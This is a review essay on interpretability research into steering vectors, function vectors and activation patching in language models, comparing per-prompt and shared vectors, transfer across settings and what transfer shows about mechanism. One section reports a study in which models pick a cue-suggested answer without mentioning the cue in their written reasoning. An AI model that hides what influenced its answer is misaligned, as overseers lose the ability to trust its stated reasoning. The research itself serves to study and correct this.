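The best choice of donors depends on the experiment. For the yes-or-no questions, the experimenter should use donors with the same correct answer and donors with the opposite one. Suppose accuracy is 90% with each prompt's own vector, 89% with same-answer donors and 65% with opposite-answer donors (invented numbers). The vectors would then carry little useful information beyond "yes" or "no". For safety, the experimenter should compare donors from the same scenario with donors from a different one. If same-scenario donors work as well as each prompt's own vector, a few shared vectors would be enough.

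The audio experiment is the best suited to a swap test, because the added text is the same for every question and contains no answer. If a question's own vector worked better there than another question's, that would be good evidence that the vector contains information specific to its question, though this information might be the model's own first guess at the answer. Shih and colleagues build pairs of correct and shuffled prompts for each query, and these could also supply per-prompt vectors without adding an answer to the text.

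The score has to count the correct answers a vector makes wrong as well as the errors it fixes. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) built a vector from randomly assigned success and failure labels. The vector nominally corrected 100% of the errors because it changed every "entailment" answer to "contradiction". A vector swapped in from another prompt could score just as well if all the recipient prompts needed the same correction.

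### The same vector can help one prompt and hurt another

If prompts need different vectors, a shared vector should work on some and fail on others. Braun and colleagues measured how often a shared vector fails in Llama 2-7B, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of an AI assistant. For each set, they averaged the differences from 250 prompts and tested the resulting vector on 500 others. On about a third of the test prompts, the vector made the desired answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

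A shared vector may fail on some prompts because they resist steering by any vector, or because that vector is wrong for them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2025), provides some evidence for the second explanation. It compares vectors built from seven types of prompt. Question sets that were easy to steer with one vector were mostly easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Correlations across individual prompts were much lower, and some were negative. If the failures were due to the prompts alone, the same prompts should have resisted every vector. The scores are computed from the model's logits without random sampling, so chance variation between runs can't explain these low correlations.

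This makes it plausible that a better-matched vector would help, but neither work tests a prompt's own vector. Both use the individual differences only to build the average and study its geometry.

Shared vectors worked better, and backfired less often, on question sets whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. Length partly explains this, because differences that point in different directions have a short average, as in the calculation above. Braun finds this pattern in the measured lengths. Since most of the experiments use the vector at its raw length, the effect on some question sets may be weak partly because the vector is short. But a short vector should only make the effect smaller, so it doesn't explain why so many prompts moved in the wrong direction.

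The second predictor is how well the vector's direction separates activations for the desired and undesired answers. Braun projects both groups onto that direction and calculates

d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the projected values. If the means are +1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group gives d′ = 4 and clear separation, while a standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1 and a large overlap. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) takes up this index in its work on reducing the search for steering settings.

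Agreement between the differences isn't enough for good steering. Adding an instruction or examples to the prompts made the differences agree much more, but no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. The extra agreement may only reflect the added text, which is the same for every prompt in a set. Disagreement can also have a trivial cause. In the standard prompts, Braun and colleagues record the activation at an appended answer such as "Yes" or "No". If the desired answer is "Yes" for some prompts and "No" for others, as in the questions about images, part of the difference changes sign from prompt to prompt.

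### Does it matter where the vector came from?

Researchers can also swap vectors between settings and record the results in a train-by-test table. Each row is a setting that supplies a vector, each column is a setting where they test it, and the diagonal holds the cases where the two are the same. These tables show whether a vector's effect depends on the setting it came from, but they use shared vectors, so they give no information about single prompts.

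In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built such tables for a safety problem. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor or a hint in the metadata. Models often choose the suggested answer without mentioning the cue in their written reasoning, and the vectors are meant to make them mention it. Each vector is the difference between the average activations on responses that mention the cue and on responses that don't.

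The results depended heavily on the setting where the vector was tested, and much less on the setting it came from. With the professor cue, steering Gemma-3 12B raised the share of responses that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU (a broad knowledge test), 10 on BBH (reasoning puzzles) and 6 on GPQA. Steering had little effect on the two smaller models. Across the off-diagonal cells, where a vector from one setting was tested in another, the transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with the effect of the test setting's own vector, at 0.87 for tables of cues and 0.97 for tables of datasets. Its correlations with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting were only 0.11 and 0.22.

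The high correlations are partly an artefact, because both numbers in each pair come from the same test questions and the same unsteered responses. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets. They attribute the remaining gap from a perfect correlation to the smaller samples. That explanation is reasonable for datasets, but the estimate for cues is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

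Each setting also had its own layer, so it's hard to compare settings along the diagonal. MMLU might look easy to steer only because its vector went into a better layer. But transferred vectors kept the layers chosen for their original settings, and the effects within a column were still similar. This suggests that the test setting matters beyond the choice of layer.

Some vectors worked better on a different dataset than on the one they came from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from BBH and MMLU had no clear effect on their own datasets but increased mentions of the cue on GPQA. Testing them only on their own datasets would have missed this effect.

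Similar values throughout each column of a table fit both task-shared and generic content, and telling these apart requires random vectors of the same length. Part of the effect on GPQA looks like undirected disturbance. With the professor cue, steering Gemma-3 12B added a mention of the cue to 22% of all responses and removed it from 16%. With the grader cue, it did each in 15% of responses. On MMLU, however, a vector optimised towards a sentence about considering the hints in the problem, without naming any cue, did about as well as the others. Four ways of building the vector gave gains of 24 to 28 points, which suggests that they all carry something like a general tendency to discuss hints.

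In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) seem to find the opposite. They built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhetorical questions or a formal tone, from answers to short general questions. Many of the vectors had less effect on summaries and emails, and the loss was greater for summaries. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, the vectors for second-person narration and headers transferred poorly, while the effect of the tweet-style vector became stronger.

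The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Subbiah and colleagues vary the setting where they test a vector but not the setting they build it from. Suppose a vector for rhetorical questions scores 80 on general questions and 30 on summaries (invented numbers). If a vector built from summaries also scores 30 on summaries, then summaries are hard to steer and the source makes no difference. If it scores 80, the first vector failed to transfer. The study can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't include a vector built from summaries.

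Some of the loss may also come from the measurements. One model scored the general questions from 0 to 100, and a different model scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Subbiah and colleagues tuned the layer and strength on general questions with the same judge that produced the reported scores, so those scores are probably too favourable as a baseline. But some of the changes must be real, because a difference in scale would not make some styles weaker and others stronger.

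### Before or after the behaviour appears

A vector also depends on where in the source text the experimenter reads the activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied this position and kept every later step the same. They steered three models towards 20 targets, including mentioning coffee, using many emojis and refusing requests. The table gives the average success rate, counting only responses that stayed readable.

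| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The answers alone are the worst source for a vector, even though they show the behaviour openly. The best source in this comparison is the last token before the answer, when the model has read the instruction but hasn't acted on it. Ye and colleagues infer that a vector works better when it represents what the model is about to do than when it records what the model has already written. Further tests support this. Prompts that stop just before the target word, such as "Before bed, I like to settle down with my", gave the best results in all three models when they also included an instruction and examples.

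These figures are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so they show how well each source can perform, not how well it usually does. The ranking also varies by model. In Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over the instruction, question and answer scored slightly higher than reading the last token before the answer (0.527 against 0.506).

Braun and colleagues found no clear difference between reading activations before the answer and reading them at the answer. They measured only the choice between two answer tokens, while Ye and colleagues scored whole responses to open questions. A vector that holds a finished answer may be enough to change one token but not to make the model write in a certain way.

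The two per-prompt methods are harder to compare because they read activations at different positions. Ieong and colleagues read theirs just before the answer, while Parekh and colleagues read theirs from the completion, using its last token for safety and the average over its tokens for questions about images. Activations from those completions may carry the answer itself even if they are a poor source for behaviour. A per-prompt vector could then beat a shared one on yes-or-no questions because it carries the answer, an advantage it would not have in the audio models. Testing both methods on the same questions, with activations from both positions, would show whether the position explains the different results.

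## Does transfer show how the model itself does the task?

A transferred vector can lead a model to the right answer without reproducing how the model normally gets that answer from its prompt. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to steer the model, but researchers who use transfer as evidence of how the model does the task need to know whether the edit restores something the model normally computes or produces the same answer in another way.

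Shih and colleagues found mixed evidence. When they changed a value inside the model in a puzzle, the model used the new value in its next steps. But with function vectors, they got the right answers only by adding vectors many times longer than the change that correct examples normally cause at that point in the model.

### Changing a value that the model goes on to use

The puzzle has eight states. Each combines a visible part, which has four possible values, with a hidden bit. A prompt gives a starting state and a list of moves. The visible part depends only on which moves occur, but the hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model has to update it move by move. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the state after every move before giving the final state. They ran two versions of the puzzle, based on the multiplication rules of the groups Q₈ and D₈.

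They then edited the activation at the token where the text states the current hidden bit, at layer 12. If s is the current state and s̃ is the same state with the opposite bit, the edit is

h ← h + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

where μ is the average activation for a state and P keeps only a 16-dimensional part associated with the hidden bit. The text still showed the old bit, so the new one existed only in the activation.

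The model applied the next move to the edited state on 80% of prompts in Q₈ and 91% in D₈. With random edits of the same dimension, it did so on only about 2%, because it kept using the old bit.

The edit could produce these figures just by pushing the model towards one of the two answers. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. In the invented example below, the current bit is 1 and the edit is meant to make it 0.

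| Next move | Answer without the edit | Answer if the edit changes the state | Answer if the edit only pushes towards 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses the bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model's answers changed with the move, as they should if the edit changes the state. The model gave the bit required by the actual move more often than the bit required by the other move, by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈.

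Another control is also a donor-transfer test. The donor is a real prompt that has reached the edited state, but its own next bit differs from the one the recipient's move requires. The model followed the recipient's move on 80% of prompts in Q₈ and 90% in D₈, and gave the donor's next bit on the rest. The donor's activation therefore supplied a state, and in most cases the model worked out the next state itself.

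The edit's effect depended on how the model was trained. Mistral-7B, trained to write every state, reached 93% and 94%, with gaps of 84 to 89 points on the two controls. The edit left the original model and a version trained to give only final answers at chance. In both, a classifier could still read the bit perfectly at the same token, because the bit is the word written there.

In those tests, Shih and colleagues supplied the correct list of states up to the edit. When the Qwen model wrote its own list, the edit redirected the next state on 90% of prompts in D₈ but only 66% in Q₈, below the 70% threshold they had set in advance for success. These figures exclude lists that already contained an error, which made up more than half of the lists in Q₈. The final answer followed the edit in 85% of cases in D₈ and 72% in Q₈.

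The stored value is compact, since one direction is enough to change it in Q₈ and two in D₈. The model reads the value differently in each group. In Q₈, blocking one attention link at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, while in D₈ blocking four links together removed 69%.

The experiment gives strong evidence that these models use the edited activation as a record of the state, because the same edit has different effects under different moves. But these models were trained to write such records and continue from them, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model stores a task like "give the antonym" in the same way.

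### A similar result from a different edit

Shih and colleagues also built function vectors to flip the hidden bit in Q₈. These produced the intended next bit on 64% of new prompts, compared with 80% for the direct edit. The two edits look similar judged by the answers, but the function vector's edit was 2.19 times as large as the direct edit, its median cosine similarity to the direct edit was only 0.254, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that hold the bit.

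They conclude that the function vector doesn't write directly into the place where the model keeps the state. Their own numbers leave more room for that possibility than this suggests. The part of the function vector that points along the direct edit has a relative size of about

2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56

so the function vector contains the direct edit at a little over half strength. That would take the activation just past the midpoint between the two states, which may be enough to flip the bit on many prompts. Removing this part from the function vector and repeating the test would show whether the rest does anything.

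### Function vectors and natural activations

Most tasks have no known state that an experimenter could edit. For these, Shih and colleagues tested a weaker idea, that a function vector recreates the activation the model naturally produces when it does the task. They call this the correspondence hypothesis.

Each recipient prompt contains ten examples with shuffled answers and has a matching donor prompt with the correct answers. The natural change is the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token. If the hypothesis is right, patching in the donor's activation at the chosen layer and adding the function vector, scaled to the length of the natural change, should both work.

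Shih and colleagues used a past-tense task in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 7 and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 8. At the strengths that worked best in calibration, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The table gives normalised effects over 64 new prompts per model.

| Intervention at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
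|---|---|---|
| Donor's activations at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Donor's activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Prompt's own natural change, length of the function vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts, same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
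| Other task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Neither prediction held. The activation that correct examples produce had almost no effect by itself, and the function vector at natural length had almost none either. The score of 1 for patching every later layer isn't evidence for a mechanism, because that patch includes the last layer, whose activation determines the next token.

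The near-zero effect at natural length is expected if the effect is proportional to length. Shrinking Qwen's vector by a factor of 77 would then reduce the effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which is the measured value, though its confidence interval includes zero. The test shows that a change of natural size at this layer and position is too small to redirect the answer.

Of the directions compared in Llama, only the function vector clearly pushed the model towards the right answer, and the random vector pushed it away. The prompt's own natural change, multiplied by 26, moved the answer slightly the wrong way, so the function vector is not simply a larger version of that change. In Qwen, the natural change worked about as well as the function vector at the same length, but so did the vector for another task.

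The same rows compare a steering vector taken from the prompt's own change with a shared vector averaged over 45 other prompts. In Qwen, the per-prompt vector scored 0.612 and the shared one scored 0.613. These scores show no sign that the per-prompt vector carries useful content specific to its prompt, although the confidence intervals are wide and the vectors are far longer than natural ones.

### Why one-layer patches worked in 2023

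Hendel and colleagues also patched one token at one layer, and their vectors worked well. They used the layer where patching worked best, in the middle of the model, whereas Shih and colleagues used the layer where adding a function vector worked best, about a quarter of the way up. At that depth, the last token's activation may contain little information from the examples, which would explain why the natural change is so small. Variengien and Winsor's patches also had no effect in early layers.

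The recipients also differ, since Hendel's main test used bare prompts, while Shih's recipients still contained ten misleading examples that the later layers could attend to. These examples may have weakened the patch, but they probably aren't the main reason it failed, because the patched vectors in Hendel's conflict test mostly overrode the examples. Patching every layer of Shih's two models in turn would show whether the natural activation becomes sufficient at a later layer.

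Shih and colleagues acknowledge that they examined one task and one layer per model, both selected because steering worked there, so the contrast in the table does not establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama. They also note that their patch does not rule out a task state that is at another token, spread over several activations, or built later in the model.

### Tracing the vector through later layers

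Shih and colleagues tested whether the model quickly turns the function vector into its own task representation, in which case it would no longer need the vector after a few layers. They added each of 14 vectors, across four tasks, at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later layer. Early subtraction always removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they did not subtract the vector until layers 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama. By those layers, the comparison directions had also begun to affect the answer, so the experiment gives no evidence of an early, self-sustaining task state.

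They also changed how the model had to report its answer. The prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and a second version swapped the labels. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is correct. Then

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S measures a push towards the correct answer, and T measures a push towards one label regardless of its meaning. S was slightly negative in both models (−0.32 and −0.25), although without steering they followed the assigned labels on 93% and 70% of pairs.

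This rules out a general signal to choose whatever is correct. It is weaker evidence on whether the vector carries translation or the past tense, because a vector that helps a model produce a Spanish word may not help it find the label next to that word. The multiple-choice results in *Causality ≠ Invariance* suggest that finding the label is hard with function vectors in general.

### Steering outside the normal range

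An unusually large edit may work through what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways, meaning units, directions or subcircuits that are inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affect behaviour once an intervention activates them. These pathways can be harmless, but finding one does not reveal the mechanism the model normally uses.

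An edit that pushes activations beyond their natural levels doesn't necessarily work through a hidden pathway. *MoRFI* (2026) used steering to reverse a shift in activations between two versions of a model, and the best edits went well past the levels of the version they were meant to restore. The paper suggests that later layers may correct for imprecise edits and turn many different activations into similar outputs. If so, the large vector would still work through the model's normal computation. Shih's data can't distinguish the two accounts, because the comparison covers only the size of the edit where it enters, not what happens to it in later layers.

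Some experiments avoid the problem by keeping activations within their natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that its edited activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and lengths within about 10% of them, roughly the variation between ordinary prompts. Edits at the next token moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, which disturbance alone would not explain.

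### A function vector for the wrong operation

Function vectors can also pass several common checks and still encode a different operation from the one in the examples. In an informal experiment from August 2026, researchers built function vectors in Llama-3.2-3B to move a month forward by k places, with k from 0 to 11 (for k = 3, March becomes June). They built one set from examples that used all 12 months and five more sets from examples that used fewer.

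The checks looked good. The model could do the task from the examples, and vectors built from separate halves of the prompts had cosine similarities of at least 0.98. Even with the worst set, adding the vectors to bare prompts raised accuracy from 8% to 26%.

The researchers found the problem in the outputs, where many of the vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever the intended shift. To measure this, they subtracted the share of answers that named a neighbouring month from the share of correct answers, using only shifts of 2 to 10, for which a neighbour is always wrong.

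| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, hardest shift | Correct minus neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

With the September–December vectors, 95% of outputs were neighbouring months. The researchers tried 672 combinations of layer, strength and vector set to make the failing vectors work, and none gave a positive score.

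The 26% average accuracy obscured the failure because it included the easy shifts. A model that gets only shifts of 0, 1 and 11 right would score 3/12, or 25%. The vectors must still carry some information about k. Each output is correct for exactly one of the 12 shifts, so vectors that had the same effect for every k would average at most 1/12, or 8%. That information seems to be enough to tell only the smallest shifts apart.

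When the model was given the examples themselves, it did the intended task, even for months the examples left out. So it must have used information that the function vector didn't capture. This is the clearest reason not to treat the vector as a summary of the model's method, at least for this task.

The researchers blame the failures on the small number of different months per prompt. But all four failing sets also consisted of consecutive months, while the two successful ones did not. Examples using four scattered months, such as January, April, July and October, would separate these explanations. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of task, and Hendel's method produced no working vectors for the middle shifts even with all 12 months.

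### Heads that matter but don't transfer

Quirke found the reverse case, where parts of a model matter for a task and contain readable information about it but don't transfer the task to another prompt. The experiments tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on questions about arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

Quirke first set the output of each attention head to zero and selected heads whose removal hurt performance on one kind of question more than on the others. Simple classifiers identified the kind of question from the top five heads with 76–93% accuracy. Quirke then removed selected heads and restored their original outputs, either only at the prompt tokens or only at the answer tokens. If restoring the outputs at the prompt tokens repairs the damage, the head does something useful before the answer begins.

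A head that passes all these tests is a good candidate for one that selects the operation. To check, Quirke patched its output from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt with the same template and possible answers but a different operation, such as "which is largest?" and "which is smallest?". Quirke counted a patch as a transfer only if it changed which answer ranked first and outperformed patches from donors with the recipient's operation, patches from donors with the recipient's answer, and random edits of the same size.

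The table lists the heads whose damage Quirke could mostly repair at the prompt tokens, along with the change in the log-probability of the donor's answer.

| Model and questions | Heads moved | Damage repaired | Change for the donor's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Top head | 82% | +1.209 | Same-operation donors: +1.338 |
| Qwen, times | Top five | 72% | +1.328 | Same-operation donors: +1.600 |
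| Llama, digits | Third head | 100% | +0.001 | First choice changed in 0.9% of prompts |
| Llama, comparison | Second head | 95% | −0.210 | First choice never changed |
| Llama, comparison | Third head | 104% | −0.015 | First choice never changed |
| Mistral, dates | Top head | 102% | +0.001 | First choice never changed |
| Mistral, dates | Top five | 98% | −0.006 | First choice never changed |
| Mistral, comparison | Top head | 95% | +0.126 | Same-operation donors had a similar effect |
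| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 83% | +0.088 | Same-answer donors lowered accuracy at least as much |

The patch did not transfer the operation in any of the nine cases. In five, it had almost no effect or made the donor's answer less likely. In the other four it had an effect, but so did patches from the control donors, which shared the recipient's operation in three cases and the recipient's answer in the fourth.

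Qwen's most important arithmetic head failed at an earlier stage. Restoring the head at the prompt tokens repaired 2% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired all of the damage. Quirke interprets it as a head that supports the answer once the model is producing it. Even that role isn't specific to arithmetic, because removing the head hurt generated answers to other questions about as much.

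Random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question as well as the selected heads did, so the readable information was not specific to the selected heads. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that most tokens contained information about the task but could not transfer it.

### How much the failed transfers show

The test is demanding because the recipient prompt contains an explicit request for a different operation. The patch changes only one to five heads, so every other head can still attend to that request. Hendel's conflict test was easier in this respect because it replaced the whole residual stream at the arrow.

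Some of the heads also seem unlikely to carry an operation. Qwen's top head for clock times and Llama's third head for digits are both in the first layer, where the only earlier step is looking up the token embeddings. They can pass on a word such as "after", but not the result of working out which operation it calls for.

Quirke tested whether the method can detect a transferable state. In Qwen, a function vector raised the success rate on comparison questions from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't say which comparison to make. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector never succeeded. The method can therefore detect a vector that fills in missing information, but this test doesn't show that it can detect one that overrides an instruction.

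In a second check, Quirke trained a small transformer from scratch three times to add and subtract. Only one of the networks developed a compact activation that could override the written operation. In that network, the transferred direction raised the rate of donor-operation answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. Overriding is therefore possible in principle, but the result concerns a residual-stream direction in a toy model, not attention heads in a large one, so Quirke doesn't claim that the large models lack a transferable state.

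Another experiment used two-step arithmetic problems, such as (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A classifier could easily read the first operation from Qwen's activations. Quirke added the direction that separates plus from minus while the model wrote its answer, but the answer for the other operation appeared in none of 32 trials in either direction. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore 11%. The result was the same for (a ± b) + c. For the multiplication problems, one of the two directions hardly affected the output, so its failure is weaker evidence.

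Nadaf reports the opposite for function vectors, where steering sometimes worked even though the logit lens did not reveal the answer. If both results are right, being able to read something from an activation does not reliably predict whether it will transfer.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector as the model's own. For a small edit, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

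change ≈ α·J·v

where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the scores are to each direction in the activation. Suppose there is a vector n for which J·n = 0. Then

J·(v + n) = J·v

so v and v + n have the same effect. The vector n can be as long as we like, which gives infinitely many different vectors with identical results.

The algebra is correct, but the proof relies on a single set of directions that are inert on every prompt, and it doesn't establish that one exists. The paper's definition of equivalent vectors requires equal outputs on every prompt, so n must be inert on all of them. But J depends on the prompt, so a direction that does nothing in one prompt may matter in another. The vocabulary is also much larger than the residual stream's dimension, so J may have no exactly inert directions, only ones with weak effects.

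Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions are inert doesn't settle this. It counts the directions in which activations vary across 200 prompts, and 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, however the model works. They acknowledge that they have not verified that these directions are the ones the output ignores.

The main experiment added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Classifiers found little difference in the resulting text. But a direct comparison of next-token scores suggests that the perpendicular directions are not truly inert. A perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed the scores by 54–105% as much as steering did.

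Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this change was smaller than the difference between steering with v and steering with a random vector of equal length, but geometry alone would explain that. The distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times their length, so if the model were equally sensitive in every direction, the expected ratio of the change to the difference would be 1/√2, or 0.71. The measured ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

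They also compared each steering vector with one from another method, which takes the direction in which the activations vary most. The pairs had cosine similarities from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the classifiers rated their outputs much the same. That would be striking if both vectors had strong effects, but the test compares the two steered outputs with each other, so two vectors that each did very little would also get similar ratings.

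A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. Any test based on outputs detects only the part of a vector that later layers respond to on the tested prompts, so the rest of the vector could be anything. Shih's two ways of flipping the hidden bit are a practical example. They have a cosine similarity of 0.254 and success rates of 64% and 80%.

The linear formula may also be a poor description of the vectors people use in practice. In a supplementary test, Shih and colleagues removed the part of each function vector that should affect the choice between the two answers under this approximation. The effect hardly changed, from 0.544 to 0.545 in Qwen and from 0.824 to 0.796 in Llama. They treat the test as inconclusive because a numerical check narrowly failed. If the result holds up, we can infer little about vectors 26 or 77 times the natural size from a proof for small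 edits.

### From a result to a mechanism

A successful transfer justifies a stronger conclusion when the same vector has different effects in different prompts. If adding one fixed vector makes a model answer "Rome" for "Italy" and "Lima" for "Peru", the vector can't just be pushing the model towards a particular word. The later layers must be combining it with the query, much as Shih's model combined the edited bit with the next move. So function vectors that work across many queries show that a model can use the vector to select a task.

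It takes separate evidence to show that the model selects the task this way when it reads real examples. That claim becomes plausible if the model's own activation works when patched in at its natural size, activations from other tasks don't work, and disabling the same site in an ordinary run makes the model worse at the task. Hendel's patches meet the first condition at the right layer. Shih's function vectors steer well but don't meet it at the layers tested. Experimenters should also choose test cases where a likely wrong operation gives a different answer from the right one, as the month vectors show.

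A failed transfer is evidence only about the site, size and kind of recipient tested, and only if a known vector succeeds under the same conditions. Quirke's function vector worked when the prompt left the comparison open, so a failure under those conditions would be informative. There is no comparable success in a large model for prompts that already name another operation, so the failed head transfers could mean either that the heads don't carry the operation or that patching a few heads is too weak to replace the one named in the prompt.
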